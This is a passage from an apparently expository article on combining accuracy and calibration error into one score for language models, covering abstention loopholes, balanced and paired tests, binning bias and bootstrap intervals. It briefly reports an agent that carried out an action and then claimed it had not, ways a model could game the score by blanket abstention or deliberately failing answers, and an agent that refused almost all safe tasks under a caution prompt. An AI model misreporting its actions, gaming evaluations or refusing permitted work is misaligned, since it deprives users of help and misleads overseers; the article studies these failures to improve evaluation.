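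However, some of the published figures don't follow from these formulas. The calibration part for Mistral-8x22B is published as 0.91, but the formula gives 0.50, or about 0.60 if the model is recalibrated first. The published scores of the bottom three models are also higher than the means of their parts. Falcon-7B's parts are 0, 0.51 and 0.41, which average 0.31, not the published 0.52, and LLaMA-3-7B's average 0.38, not 0.57. Mistral-7B should have 0.58 instead of 0.63, which would put it below the paper's threshold of 0.60 for moderate reliability. These corrections change the distances between the models' scores but not their order. Because the score is a mean, Falcon-7B still gets 0.31 with a zero for calibration, whereas a product of the three parts would be zero.

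*Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) uses a broader mean to choose among nine classifiers of cervical cell images. It rescales eight metrics so that higher is better, then weights them equally. Three of the metrics, including accuracy, measure classification. The other five measure reliability: ECE, the ECE of the worst-calibrated class, two measures of the quality of the probabilities, and a measure of how well the model can set aside its likely errors. Reliability therefore receives five eighths of the total weight. Adding another calibration metric to an equally weighted list like this increases reliability's share of the weight, even if the new metric largely repeats the information in ECE.

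Albzour and Lam combined the two top-ranked classifiers by averaging their probabilities. To test whether the choice of classifiers depended on the metric weights, they repeated the ranking with 5,000 random sets of weights and selected the same pair in 96.8 percent of them. Removing any one metric didn't change the choice. These results suggest that moderate changes in the weights would rarely change the choice. But with eight metrics, the distribution they used gives ECE more than half the total weight in fewer than one draw in a hundred. The test therefore provides little evidence about which pair they would have selected if calibration counted as much as all the other metrics combined.

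The choice of this pair was stable, but the pair was not clearly better than the best single model. It reduced the ECE of the worst class by 36 percent, but none of the improvements on individual metrics was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p of at least 0.168). The calibration figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because for each part of the data, the researchers kept whichever version of the probabilities, corrected or uncorrected, had the lower ECE on that same part.

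### The case for two separate numbers

Luo and Deshwal (2025), in *COM-BOM*, treat accuracy and calibration as separate objectives instead of combining them when they choose the worked examples to include in a model's prompt. They look for a Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Suppose that a developer tests three prompts:

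| Prompt | A | E | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.651 |
| Second | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.651 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.619 |

The third prompt is worse than the first on both measures, so a developer can reject it without a combined score. The other two are on the frontier, and their products are practically equal. A developer whose system passes low-confidence cases to a person may prefer the first, while one whose users never see the confidence may prefer the second. Ranking prompts by the product hides this choice, because the formula already sets how much accuracy offsets a given calibration error.

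COM-BOM searches for the frontier without testing every possible set of examples. For each set it tests, it uses agreement among sampled answers as the confidence, so the same samples yield both A and E. It then fits one statistical model to the accuracy results and another to the ECE results, and uses both to pick the next set, favouring the one expected to add most to the area that the frontier covers on a plot of the two measures. Luo and Deshwal argue that this gives a global view of the options that merging the objectives into one number would miss. They report that on several tasks from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method improved the two objectives together as well as or better than its competitors.

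If an option lies where the frontier dips inward between two other options, no choice of weights will give it the highest weighted mean. A developer who tries many weights may therefore never find it.

Wen and colleagues also recommend reporting several measures because, they argue, no single metric captures all aspects of performance. These cover task performance, abstention performance, how often the model answers, and the trade-off between answering more and answering accurately.

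A frontier often doesn't produce a single winner. If each gain in accuracy among 20 models comes with a worse ECE, all 20 are on the frontier, and a buyer who needs one model still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for better calibration. A combined score makes that decision explicit, provided the evaluator also publishes A and E. On its own, a score of 0.651 could come from either of the first two prompts or from a perfectly calibrated model that is right on 65.1 percent of items.

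## Why abstaining on everything does not pay, and when it still does

Suppose a model receives 100 requests, correctly answers the only one it is certain about, and abstains on the other 99. If the evaluator computes A and E over answered items only, A is 1, E is 0, and the model gets a perfect score of 1.0.

Selective accuracy, the usual name for accuracy over answered items, is a common measure. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improved by up to 15 percent when a small Qwen model judged its own solutions and withheld those it had little confidence in. Such a gain is hard to interpret without the share of questions the model still answered, because withholding more answers often raises selective accuracy by itself.

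Counting every abstention as right opens a similar loophole. The model can abstain on everything and report a confidence of 1 each time, so its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly and E is 0. A test on which abstaining really is always right has the same weakness. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions, all without the context needed to answer them. Its method for enforcing abstention scores 98 to 100 percent, but a program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would score 100 percent. The paper presents this as a test of enforcement only, and it has a separate 50-question test that includes answerable questions. On that test, the method needlessly abstained on 10 percent of the answerable questions with two of the three models, which the 100-question test could not have revealed.

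*AbstentionBench* (2025) labels each item for whether a model should abstain. It focuses on abstention recall, the share of items needing abstention on which the model abstained, because the models it tested seldom abstained without good reason. Recall is therefore a fair summary of those models, but it would be a poor training target, because a model that abstained on every item would have a recall of 100 percent.

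### Blanket abstention when every item counts

Calculating A and E over every item and grading abstentions against the answer key closes these loopholes. In the 100-request example, 30 requests call for abstention. The table compares the example model with three simple policies. The figures for answering everything rest on the same assumption as before, that the model would have correctly answered two of the eight requests on which it needlessly abstained.

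| Policy | A | E | Product | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.651 | 0.815 |
| Abstain on everything, confidence 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| Abstain on everything, confidence 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.650 |
| Answer everything, confidence 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.770 |

A model that abstains on every request with full confidence scores very badly, because only 30 of its 100 decisions are right. If it reports a confidence of 0.30 each time instead, its calibration error falls to zero, even though it still doesn't distinguish between requests. To guard against this, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

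The developer doesn't need to know the exact number either. If the abstainer always reports confidence c, its E is |c − 0.30|, so a confidence of 0.40 still gives 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. One earlier run on a similar test would be enough to choose a good c.

Whether a model that never answers outranks an overconfident one depends on the rule for combining accuracy and calibration. The equal-weight mean gives the calibrated abstainer 0.65, mostly from its perfect calibration. It gives only 0.55 to the overconfident model from the earlier comparison of rules, which is right on 55 percent of items. Subtracting E from A produces the same order. The product puts the overconfident model slightly ahead, at 0.303 against 0.300, and the harmonic mean puts it further ahead, at 0.55 against 0.46.

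### When most items call for abstention

The figure of 0.30 comes from the test and not from the model. Let u be the abstention share, the share of test items on which abstaining is the right action. Blanket abstention is right on exactly those items, so its A is u and its score is

S = u × (1 − E) ≤ u

It reaches u when its confidence matches u, and it can't go higher. An honest model therefore beats the best blanket abstainer only if

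A × (1 − E) > u

Suppose that 80 of 100 requests call for abstention and the other 20 are answerable. A model correctly declines 60 of the 80 and correctly answers 15 of the 20, so its action accuracy A is 0.75 on both kinds of request. If its expected calibration error E is 0.05, it scores 0.7125. Abstaining on every request scores higher, at 0.80, but helps none of the 20 people who asked answerable questions.

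Even with perfect calibration, this model would score below blanket abstention, because it has 15 correct answers and 20 missed refusals (requests it answered but should have declined). Blanket abstention gives up all of the model's correct answers but gains every refusal it missed. Leaving calibration aside, a model therefore scores higher than blanket abstention only if its correct answers outnumber its missed refusals. The example model scores well above blanket abstention, with 52 correct answers and 12 missed refusals. If the example model's success rates on the two kinds of request and its E stayed the same while the mix changed, it would fall behind blanket abstention once u exceeded about 0.61.

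Under the forced-answer convention, a model that abstains on every question scores its own error rate instead of u. A model that would get 10 percent of the answers right could score 0.90 by always abstaining.

Ranking blanket abstention first can be sensible if the threshold for beating it has a practical meaning. Under the reward rule in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, always abstaining ranks first only if no model's accuracy on attempted items exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for an error. A user can then conclude that no model on the list is worth consulting at that penalty. Under the product, the threshold is u, which depends on how many unanswerable items the test's designers happened to include.

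That number can vary widely within one benchmark. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Dipta and Parvez (2026) give models a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and then replace one, two or all three with material about something else. Human annotators considered abstention right for about 98 percent of items with all three replaced, but for at most 4 percent of items with two replaced. Blanket abstention would therefore get an A of about 0.98 on the first group and at most 0.04 on the second. None of the ten models beat it on the fully replaced items, where even the models most willing to abstain were right 33 to 82 percent of the time. Anyone who publishes S for separate parts of a benchmark should also give u for each part.

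Al Nazi and colleagues also measure how far each model's abstention rate is from the annotators' rate, averaged over the four levels of replacement. A model that abstains on everything scores badly on this measure, but a model can score well while abstaining on the wrong items. If annotators would decline four of 100 items and the model declines four others, the gap is zero even though the model is wrong on all eight.

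### Balancing the test

One remedy is to build the test so that half its items call for abstention, which limits blanket abstention to 0.50. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) come close in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, with a benchmark of questions about images and documents. They made some questions unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image or rewriting the question to require missing information. One of the benchmark's two parts has 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions. The table gives their results on that part for two trivial policies and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under three prompts. The last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

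| Policy or prompt | Right on answerable | Right on unanswerable | A over all items | A averaged over the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Never abstain | 60.6% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Plain prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Warning about wrong answers | 59.7% | 41.7% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning first about the evidence | 64.3% | 62.8% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

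With a plain prompt, the model behaved almost exactly as if it could not abstain. Its S can't exceed its A of 0.33, so a model that always abstains and reports a confidence of 0.46 would score higher, even on a nearly balanced test. It is debatable whether that ranking is wrong, because the model answered about 182 questions correctly but also made up answers to about 250 that had none.

Developers can also cause blanket abstention unintentionally. Madhusudhan and colleagues tried a method that makes another model, Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, abstain when the probability it gives its answer is below a threshold. On both parts of the benchmark, the best threshold they found made the model abstain on every question.

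An unbalanced set of labels can have a similar effect in training. Tan and colleagues trained a model to judge whether its own text was safe. As the text became safer, most of the training labels became "safe", and the model learned to answer "safe" almost regardless of the text. On a validation set in which half the examples were unsafe, it labelled fewer than 10 percent as unsafe. When they trained the judgements only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text, accuracy on that set reached about 86 percent.

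Balancing the test can distort the calibration half of the score. Suppose that 95 percent of the requests a deployed model receives are answerable, and that the model gives a confidence of 0.95 when a request has no unusual features. On a balanced test, such requests could be answerable only half the time, so the model would seem badly overconfident even though it is well calibrated for the requests its users actually send. Balancing an existing test also discards data. The 100-request example has only 30 requests on which the model should abstain, so a balanced version would have to drop 40 of the other 70.

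### Averaging or separating the classes

An evaluator who can't change the mix of items can compute accuracy separately for each class and average the results, a measure often called balanced accuracy. *ActReview* (2026), which tests whether models can write useful peer reviews, averages the share of supported cases in which the model made a criticism and the share of unsupported cases in which it made none. A model that always abstains scores 0.50 on such a measure, whatever the mix. *ActReview* credits any criticism of a supported case, so an evaluator who adapts the measure for S would also need to check the content of the answers.

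In the test with 80 requests to decline, averaging correctly ranks the model that is right three times out of four on both classes above blanket abstention. The model keeps its A of 0.75 and its score of 0.7125, while blanket abstention drops from 0.80 to 0.50. But in the 100-request example, averaging raises the calibrated abstainer from 0.30 to 0.50 and lowers the example model from 0.651 to 0.624. Averaging raises the score of blanket abstention whenever u is below one half.

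It also makes the smaller class noisier. With 20 answerable requests and 80 others, one answerable request changes the averaged A by 0.025, four times as much as one of the others. If E still weights all requests equally, A and E reflect different mixes of requests. The evaluator can weight the requests in E the same way as in A, but the model then faces the same base-rate problem as on a balanced test.

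In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) score hazardous and safe scenarios separately for agents that can change employee records or delete databases. The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the usability rate is the share of safe scenarios in which it completed the task. They argue that an agent that refuses everything is broken, not safe, despite its perfect safety rate.

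Their results show that pooled accuracy can rise even when usability falls sharply. The test has 120 hazardous and 24 safe scenarios, so an agent that blocked everything would be right on 83 percent of them. When the researchers added a prompt telling GPT-4o to pause before risky actions, its safety rate rose from 53.3 to 83.3 percent, but its usability rate fell from 79.2 to 4.2 percent, or one scenario in 24. Pooled accuracy still rose from 0.58 to 0.70. The average of the two rates fell from 0.66 to 0.44, below the 0.50 that an agent would score by blocking everything.

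GPT-4o had a safety rate of 90.0 percent and a usability rate of 91.7 percent when a separate program checked each action before the agent could carry it out. Across all seven models, every run with this program had a higher pooled accuracy than blocking everything, and none of the 14 runs without it did. The usability rates are imprecise because a single safe scenario changes them by more than four percentage points.

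Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add a third rate, the share of refusals that named specifically what was missing, such as an employee's identifier. This rate distinguishes a useful question from a vague refusal, which count equally toward A if the answer key calls only for abstention.

Separate rates can also reveal changes that cancel out in a total. In the tests by Al Nazi and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy from 90 to 96 percent on unaltered items but lowered it from 81 to 51 percent on fully replaced ones. But separate rates don't produce a ranking unless one model is better on all of them.

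### Matching the items in pairs

*AgentAbstain* gets a single score by pairing its tasks. Each of its 263 pairs contains a complete task and an altered version set in the same simulated environment. The altered version has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed. For example, the altered version of a request to send a patient's record might leave out which patient the user means. A model passes a pair only if it acts on the complete version and abstains on the altered one, and paired accuracy is the share of pairs it passes.

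Under paired accuracy, an agent that always acts and an agent that always refuses both score zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If paired accuracy replaced A in the product, an agent that always abstained would score zero whatever its confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy of the 17 models, at 59.5 percent, and the average across models was 45.7 percent. On average, models were right on 80.6 percent of the complete tasks but 59.1 percent of the altered ones. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7 percent on complete tasks and 43.6 percent on altered ones. Its average over the two classes was 68 percent, but its paired accuracy was 39.7 percent.

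Paired accuracy is close to the product of the two separate rates, which is 40.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 59.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator with unmatched items could therefore get a similar veto by multiplying the rates. Matching still helps because it prevents a model from using differences in topic or style to guess which requests call for abstention.

The benchmark also checks what the agent did, as well as what it wrote. In 2.6 percent of the runs on altered tasks, the agent carried out the action and then claimed it hadn't. An evaluator who read only the final reply would count these runs as abstentions. In another 17.8 percent, the agent took no harmful action but stopped without telling the user why, and the benchmark counts those runs as failures.

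Pairs take a lot of work to build, and 526 tasks yield only 263 results. The confidence intervals extend about 5.5 points on either side, so Claude Opus 4.7, at 59.4 percent, is effectively tied with the leader. *AgentAbstain* generated its pairs with an automated system, and three people who checked a sample of 100 rated between 94 and 98 percent of them as well designed. Its measure of acting is looser than A, because it checks whether the agent took the required actions but not the overall quality of the result. Since every pair contributes one item of each kind, u is fixed at one half, which affects calibration as it would on any balanced test.

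### Publishing the score of the trivial policy

The easiest remedy is to publish the score a model would get on the same test by always abstaining. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a trivial agent that did well on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It returned empty responses and scored 38 percent, more than GPT-4o.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) builds the comparison into its scale by fixing the score of always abstaining at 0. An evaluator can do the same for S by computing

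(S − u) / (1 − u)

This gives 0 to the best blanket abstainer and 1 to a perfect model. The example model gets 0.50. The model that scored 0.7125 on the test with 80 requests that should be declined gets −0.44, which is worse than the best blanket abstainer.

The drawback is that the adjustment magnifies differences in S more as u grows. When u is 0.80, a chance difference of 0.02 in S becomes 0.10. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* has a similar problem because the possible gain over always abstaining shrinks as its penalty for errors rises. It reports results on two scales where this affects their interpretation. The adjustment also doesn't change how models rank on a single test, so it mainly helps readers judge whether the best model is any good.

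### The free guess on answerable items

All of these remedies reduce the benefit of excessive abstention, but the product can also fail to discourage guessing. The label convention treats a needless abstention and a wrong answer alike, so a model that is sure an answer exists will score no worse by guessing than by abstaining.

Even when the model reports its confidence accurately, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Suppose a guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. If the model guesses and reports a confidence of 0.10, it adds 0.10 right actions on average and no calibration error apart from random variation. If it abstains and reports zero confidence that abstaining is right, it adds no right actions and no calibration error.

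If the example model replaced its eight needless abstentions with guesses and got two right, A would rise to 0.72. With E unchanged, S would rise from 0.651 to 0.670. Users would get two more correct answers and six more wrong ones. The wrong answers may do little harm if users see the low confidence next to each guess, but many products show only the answer.

A model is usually unsure whether a request is answerable, so it has to compare the probability p that its answer would be right with the probability d that the request calls for abstention. Answering scores p on average and abstaining scores d, so a model that maximises A answers whenever p is greater than d. If p is 0.10 and d is 0.05, it should answer, even though nine out of ten such answers would be wrong. Under the forced-answer convention, d is 1 − p, so the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.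 This removes the incentive to guess when the answer is probably wrong, but it lets the model manipulate the score by deliberately failing its forced answers.

The problem is more serious for agents, whose mistakes can cause harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a database test in which an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same credit as one that checked it first. They also cite the finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. If the agent should have completed the task, A would also score those two outcomes the same. An evaluator who keeps the label convention has to add an explicit penalty for wrong actions to separate them.

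## How bins and small samples distort the result

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an E of zero on a real test. If it gives ten items a confidence of 0.70, it will be right on seven on average, but chance often makes it six or eight, and either way the gap is 0.10. E uses the absolute value of each gap, so a surplus of right actions in one bin can't offset a shortage in another, and chance raises the E of a calibrated model. Kumar and colleagues point out that chance may raise E by different amounts for different models, so it can also distort a ranking.

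For a calibrated bin with n_b items and a success rate of p, the average size of the gap is roughly

√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p) / n_b)

The first factor, about 0.80, is the average distance of a normally distributed quantity from its mean, in standard deviations. The second is the standard deviation of the bin's accuracy. The table applies the formula to a calibrated model whose items are divided equally among ten bins covering the range from 0 to 1. The last column shows how an error of this size changes the score of a calibrated model with an A of 0.70. Such a model would have more of its confidences in the upper half of the range, but this hardly changes the error.

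| Items in the test | Average E of a calibrated model | Score when A is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The same model therefore scores higher on a larger test, although its true score is 0.70 at every test size. Averaging E over several small tasks raises it just as using a small test does. Ten tasks of 100 items each give an average E of about 0.10, while pooling the 1,000 items gives 0.03.

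Chance also raises the scores of models with uninformative confidence relative to others. A model that always reports 0.70 puts all 100 items into one bin, so the average gap is only about 0.04 and its score is about 0.67. It scores higher than the equally accurate and calibrated model with ten different levels of confidence.

Chance raises E much less for a badly calibrated model. If a model is overconfident by 0.20 in each of ten bins with ten items each, chance widens some gaps and narrows others, and these changes mostly cancel out, so its E averages about 0.21. On a test of 100 items, the measured difference between this model and a calibrated one is therefore only about 0.11, although the true difference is 0.20.

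Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, derive the same pattern from an approximation of the ECE estimate. The estimate falls as the test set grows, most quickly when the true calibration error is low. They also used test sets of different sizes to measure image classifiers before and after recalibration. On small sets, recalibration sometimes appeared to make a model worse under the common estimates.

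### Correcting for chance

An evaluator can check how much of an E could be due to chance by assuming that every stated confidence is exactly right and calculating the E values the test would then produce. With the confidences in the worked example, a perfectly calibrated model would get an E of about 0.06 on average, and 0.07 or more in over a third of tests. The example's E of 0.07 is therefore no evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

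Small calibration errors are hard to detect even with thousands of test items. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with known calibration errors and checked how often an estimate detected them. With a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated model, detecting an error of 2 percent took more than 10,000 items. With fewer than 500 items, only errors above 10 percent could be detected reliably. These figures are for root-mean-square calibration error, so they are only a rough guide for ECE.

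Kumar and colleagues study a correction to the mean squared error that comes from weather forecasting. From each squared gap, it subtracts an estimate of what chance adds, acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1). In the worked example, this lowers the average squared gap from 0.007 to about −0.002. A true squared error can't be negative, so the result again means that chance could explain all the gaps. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of items needed for a reasonable estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of with the number of bins.

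Ordinary ECE has no such simple formula, so they estimate the effect of chance by simulation:

1. For each bin, draw a new accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, with the spread expected for that number of items.
2. Compute E from the new accuracies, and repeat many times.
3. Subtract the observed E from the average simulated E. The difference is the estimated bias.
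4. Subtract this bias from the observed E.

In the worked example, the simulated E averages 0.10, so the estimated bias is 0.03. The corrected E is 0.04, which raises S from 0.651 to 0.672.

This correction is incomplete because the simulation starts from the observed gaps, which already contain chance variation. For a perfectly calibrated model, it removes only about 41 percent of the bias on average. On the test of 100 items with ten bins, it would lower E from 0.10 to about 0.06. It can also produce a negative E, which would make S higher than A unless the evaluator sets negative values to zero. Kumar and colleagues call the method heuristic and offer no proof for it. In their experiments on two image datasets, however, its estimates were much closer than plain ECE to the values measured on the full test sets.

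Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests that the bins are so small that their accuracy is mostly due to chance. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, this method had the smallest bias overall, though a version of the squared correction with equal-count bins did better for perfectly calibrated models. Choosing among three recalibration methods by standard binned ECE gave the best one for three of the ten classifiers, while choosing by the new method gave the best one for seven.

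The method depends on the assumption that a model's true accuracy rises with its confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify this for classifiers trained to assign high probability to the right label. The assumption is weaker for the stated confidence of language models, which had no correlation with accuracy in the instruction-tuned models that Müller and colleagues tested. For such a model, accuracy may fall from the first bin to the second even when there are only two, so the method returns to a single bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

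Developers who use calibration error as a training signal face the same problem, because they often compute it on small batches. Roelofs and colleagues cite earlier work that used batches of 128 examples, and warn that simple estimates may be flawed for batches of fewer than about 1,000.

### Sudden jumps at bin edges

E can also change abruptly when the confidences barely move. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) show this with a simple case in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. Suppose a model is right on half the items and always reports 0.5, so E is 0 and S is 0.50. If it instead reports 0.501 on the items it gets right and 0.499 on the others, each confidence changes by only 0.001. But all the items at 0.501 are now right and all those at 0.499 are wrong, so E rises to 0.499 and S falls to 0.25. Swapping the two confidences gives almost the same result.

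The result depends on where the bin edges are. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an E of about 0.5. With 15 bins, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and contains both groups, so E is about 0. The same model therefore scores 0.25 with 10 bins and 0.50 with 15, the two most common bin counts.

A jump this large is unlikely in practice because it requires nearly identical confidences to have completely different outcomes. But Błasiok and colleagues also cite two experimental studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models seemed better calibrated. They add that exact ECE probably greatly overstates the error of a network that gives every input a slightly different confidence. If a calibrated model reports 100 different values close to 0.70 and each value has its own bin, the gap is about 0.30 for each of the 70 right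 actions and 0.70 for each of the 30 wrong ones. E is then about 0.42, even though the model is calibrated.

They propose measuring how far the confidences would have to move to become calibrated. The distance from calibration is

min over calibrated g of 𝔼 |c − g|

where c is the model's confidence on an item and g is the confidence that a perfectly calibrated model gives the same item. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, moving every confidence to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.001.

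The distance from calibration is never larger than ECE. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proves this for sequences of predictions by replacing each confidence with the share of correct outcomes at that confidence. The new values are calibrated, and the average change equals the ECE. The distance is also never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, because a calibrated model has no such gap. If the worked example is the full population, its distance from calibration is between 0.04 and 0.07, and using that distance in place of E would give an S between 0.651 and 0.672.

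The exact distance is hard to compute, partly because it depends on the items themselves. Two items with the same confidence may need to move to different values. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on confidences and outcomes can't determine the distance exactly. One of the measures they recommend, interval calibration error, is never below the true distance but can be as high as its square root. A true distance of 0.01 could therefore produce an interval calibration error anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10.

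One suggestion for evaluators who want to keep ordinary bins is to shift all the edges together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result. With bins of width 0.1, a random edge separates 0.499 from 0.501 only 2 percent of the time, so the expected calibration error before the addition averages about 0.01 instead of being either 0 or 0.5. Adding the width turns the result into an upper bound on the distance from perfect calibration, but the bound is loose on a small test because narrowing the bins to reduce the added width increases chance variation. Even with the best bin width, the two add up to about 0.19 for a calibrated model with 100 items spread evenly from 0 to 1, and about 0.04 with 10,000 items.

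### Smoothing instead of binning

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, avoids bin edges altogether. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, describe how it replaces the accuracy of a bin with a weighted average over nearby items. The estimated accuracy at confidence t is

μ(t) = Σ K(t − c_i) y_i / Σ K(t − c_i)

where c_i is the confidence on item i and y_i is 1 if the action was right and 0 otherwise. The weight K is largest for items whose confidence is close to t and falls off along a bell-shaped curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) notes that the curve has a special reflection, so the standard formula above leaves out an adjustment. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, both groups count almost equally at either value, so the estimated accuracy is about 0.5 and the error is close to 0. If the two groups moved further apart,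 the error would rise gradually.

The width of the curve plays the same role as the bin width, and smooth ECE sets it automatically from the data. Researchers sometimes choose it by hand when they draw the matching diagram. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* uses a width of 0.1 and finds that the smoothed diagram mostly agrees with the binned one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the width at 0.05. Readers need to know the width as much as they need to know the number of bins.

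Smoothing suits confidences that vary continuously, such as token probabilities, better than round stated values. With a smoothing width of 0.05, an item at 0.95 counts about 61 percent as much as an item at 0.90 when estimating accuracy at 0.90. Errors at the two values can then partly cancel out. Giving each value its own bin would prevent this.

Smoothing doesn't remove the effect of chance either, because the weighted average still varies from sample to sample. Roelofs and colleagues tested a different smoothing method, which had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. This result doesn't apply directly to smooth ECE, but it shows that an estimator can do well on calibrated models and badly on others. Subramani and colleagues point out that smooth ECE also gives a perfect result to a model whose confidence always equals its average success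 rate.

### Round numbers and free-text answers

A language model that mostly states confidences of 0.80, 0.90 or 0.95 uses fewer bins, so chance adds less to its E. If a calibrated model divides 100 items about equally among these three values, its E averages about 0.04. A calibrated model whose confidences fill ten bins across the same range would average about 0.08. Rounding therefore improves the score, although it makes the confidence less precise.

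But round values also make E sensitive to how bin edges are handled. Agreement among ten sampled answers can only be a multiple of 0.1, so with ten equal-width bins, every value lies on an edge. Computers store 0.1 only approximately, and in standard double precision 6 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.6. If a program computes its edges as multiples of 0.1 and includes the lower edge in each bin, it puts 0.6 in the same bin as 0.5, even though they should be separate. Giving each value its own bin, as in the worked example, avoids this problem too.

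Free-text answers add another source of error, because the evaluator has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers a question 50 times and replies "John F. Kennedy" 18 times, "JFK" 12 times and "Lyndon Johnson" 20 times. If Kennedy is right, grouping the first two replies gives a right answer with a confidence of 0.60, while counting them separately makes "Lyndon Johnson" the most common answer, which is wrong and has a confidence of 0.40. The grouping therefore affects both A and E.

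Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. The method uses a language model to group sampled answers by meaning. The most common group becomes the model's answer, and its share of the samples becomes the confidence. This share is too high on average, because the largest group is often overrepresented by chance. If a model gives two answers equally often, the larger group among ten samples has an average share of 0.62, not 0.50. Wang and colleagues also test a version that picks the answer from one half of the samples and measures its share in the other half. This removes the upward bias, but it gives too low a value whenever the first half picks an answer other than the one the model gives most often. Both errors disappear as the number of samples grows.

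They tested five commercial models on three sets of questions, with 50 answers per question. The version with separate halves had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but this doesn't prove it is more accurate. The models were overconfident, so an estimate that is too low makes them look better calibrated. Wang and colleagues show that for moderately difficult questions, this version can have the lower ECE and still be further from the true value.

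The choice between the two versions makes little difference to the combined score. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reported figures imply a score of 0.27 with one version and 0.28 with the other, using accuracy as A. The model's stated confidence gives a score of 0.16. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the same questions, stated confidence gives a higher score than the version with separate halves, 0.38 compared with 0.32.

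Two details of the experiment weaken the comparison with stated confidence. When a model's stated confidence was unreadable, Wang and colleagues entered 1.0, which increases the measured error of a model that is often wrong. GPT-5.4 grouped the answers and was also one of the five models tested. The mathematical guarantees assume the groups are correct, so they don't cover mistakes in the grouping.

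### An interval for the score

The simplest way to show the uncertainty in S is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new test of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps its outcome and its confidence. The evaluator then computes A, E and S for the new test and repeats the process, for example 1,000 times, the number Kumar and colleagues used for their intervals around the calibration error alone. The middle 95 percent of the S values is the interval. The evaluator can't get this interval by combining separate ones for A and E, because both depend on which actions were right.

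For the 100-request example, using the confidences from the worked example, the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.74. Much of this width comes from the uncertainty in accuracy, which is about 0.09 in either direction. A model that scores 0.60 on the same test might therefore be just as good.

The bootstrap adds to the chance error in E rather than correcting for it. Each resampled test varies around the original one, which already contains chance gaps, so E averages about 0.10 in the resampled tests instead of 0.07. The interval for the score is therefore centred near 0.63, below the observed 0.651. An interval for E alone would almost never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so it can't be used to test calibration.

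To compare two models, the evaluator should draw the same items for both and compute the difference in S each time. This removes the variation from drawing an easier or harder set of items. Wang and colleagues used paired draws to compare their two versions of ECE, and the difference persisted in 11 of the 15 combinations. If a test contains several runs of each question or matched pairs of tasks, the evaluator should draw whole questions or pairs, because treating related results as independent makes the interval too narrow. The interval covers only the choice of items, so a different prompt, grader or set of bins can move S outside it.

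## What a good score can hide

Even if an evaluator could measure E perfectly, on a test so large that chance and bin edges no longer mattered, the score would still leave out much of what makes confidence useful. Suppose two models are each right on 70 of 100 items, and treat these results as their true success rates. One, the flat model, reports a confidence of 0.70 on every item. The other, the sorting model, reports 0.95 on 60 items and gets 57 of them right, then reports 0.35 on the other 40 and gets 13 right.

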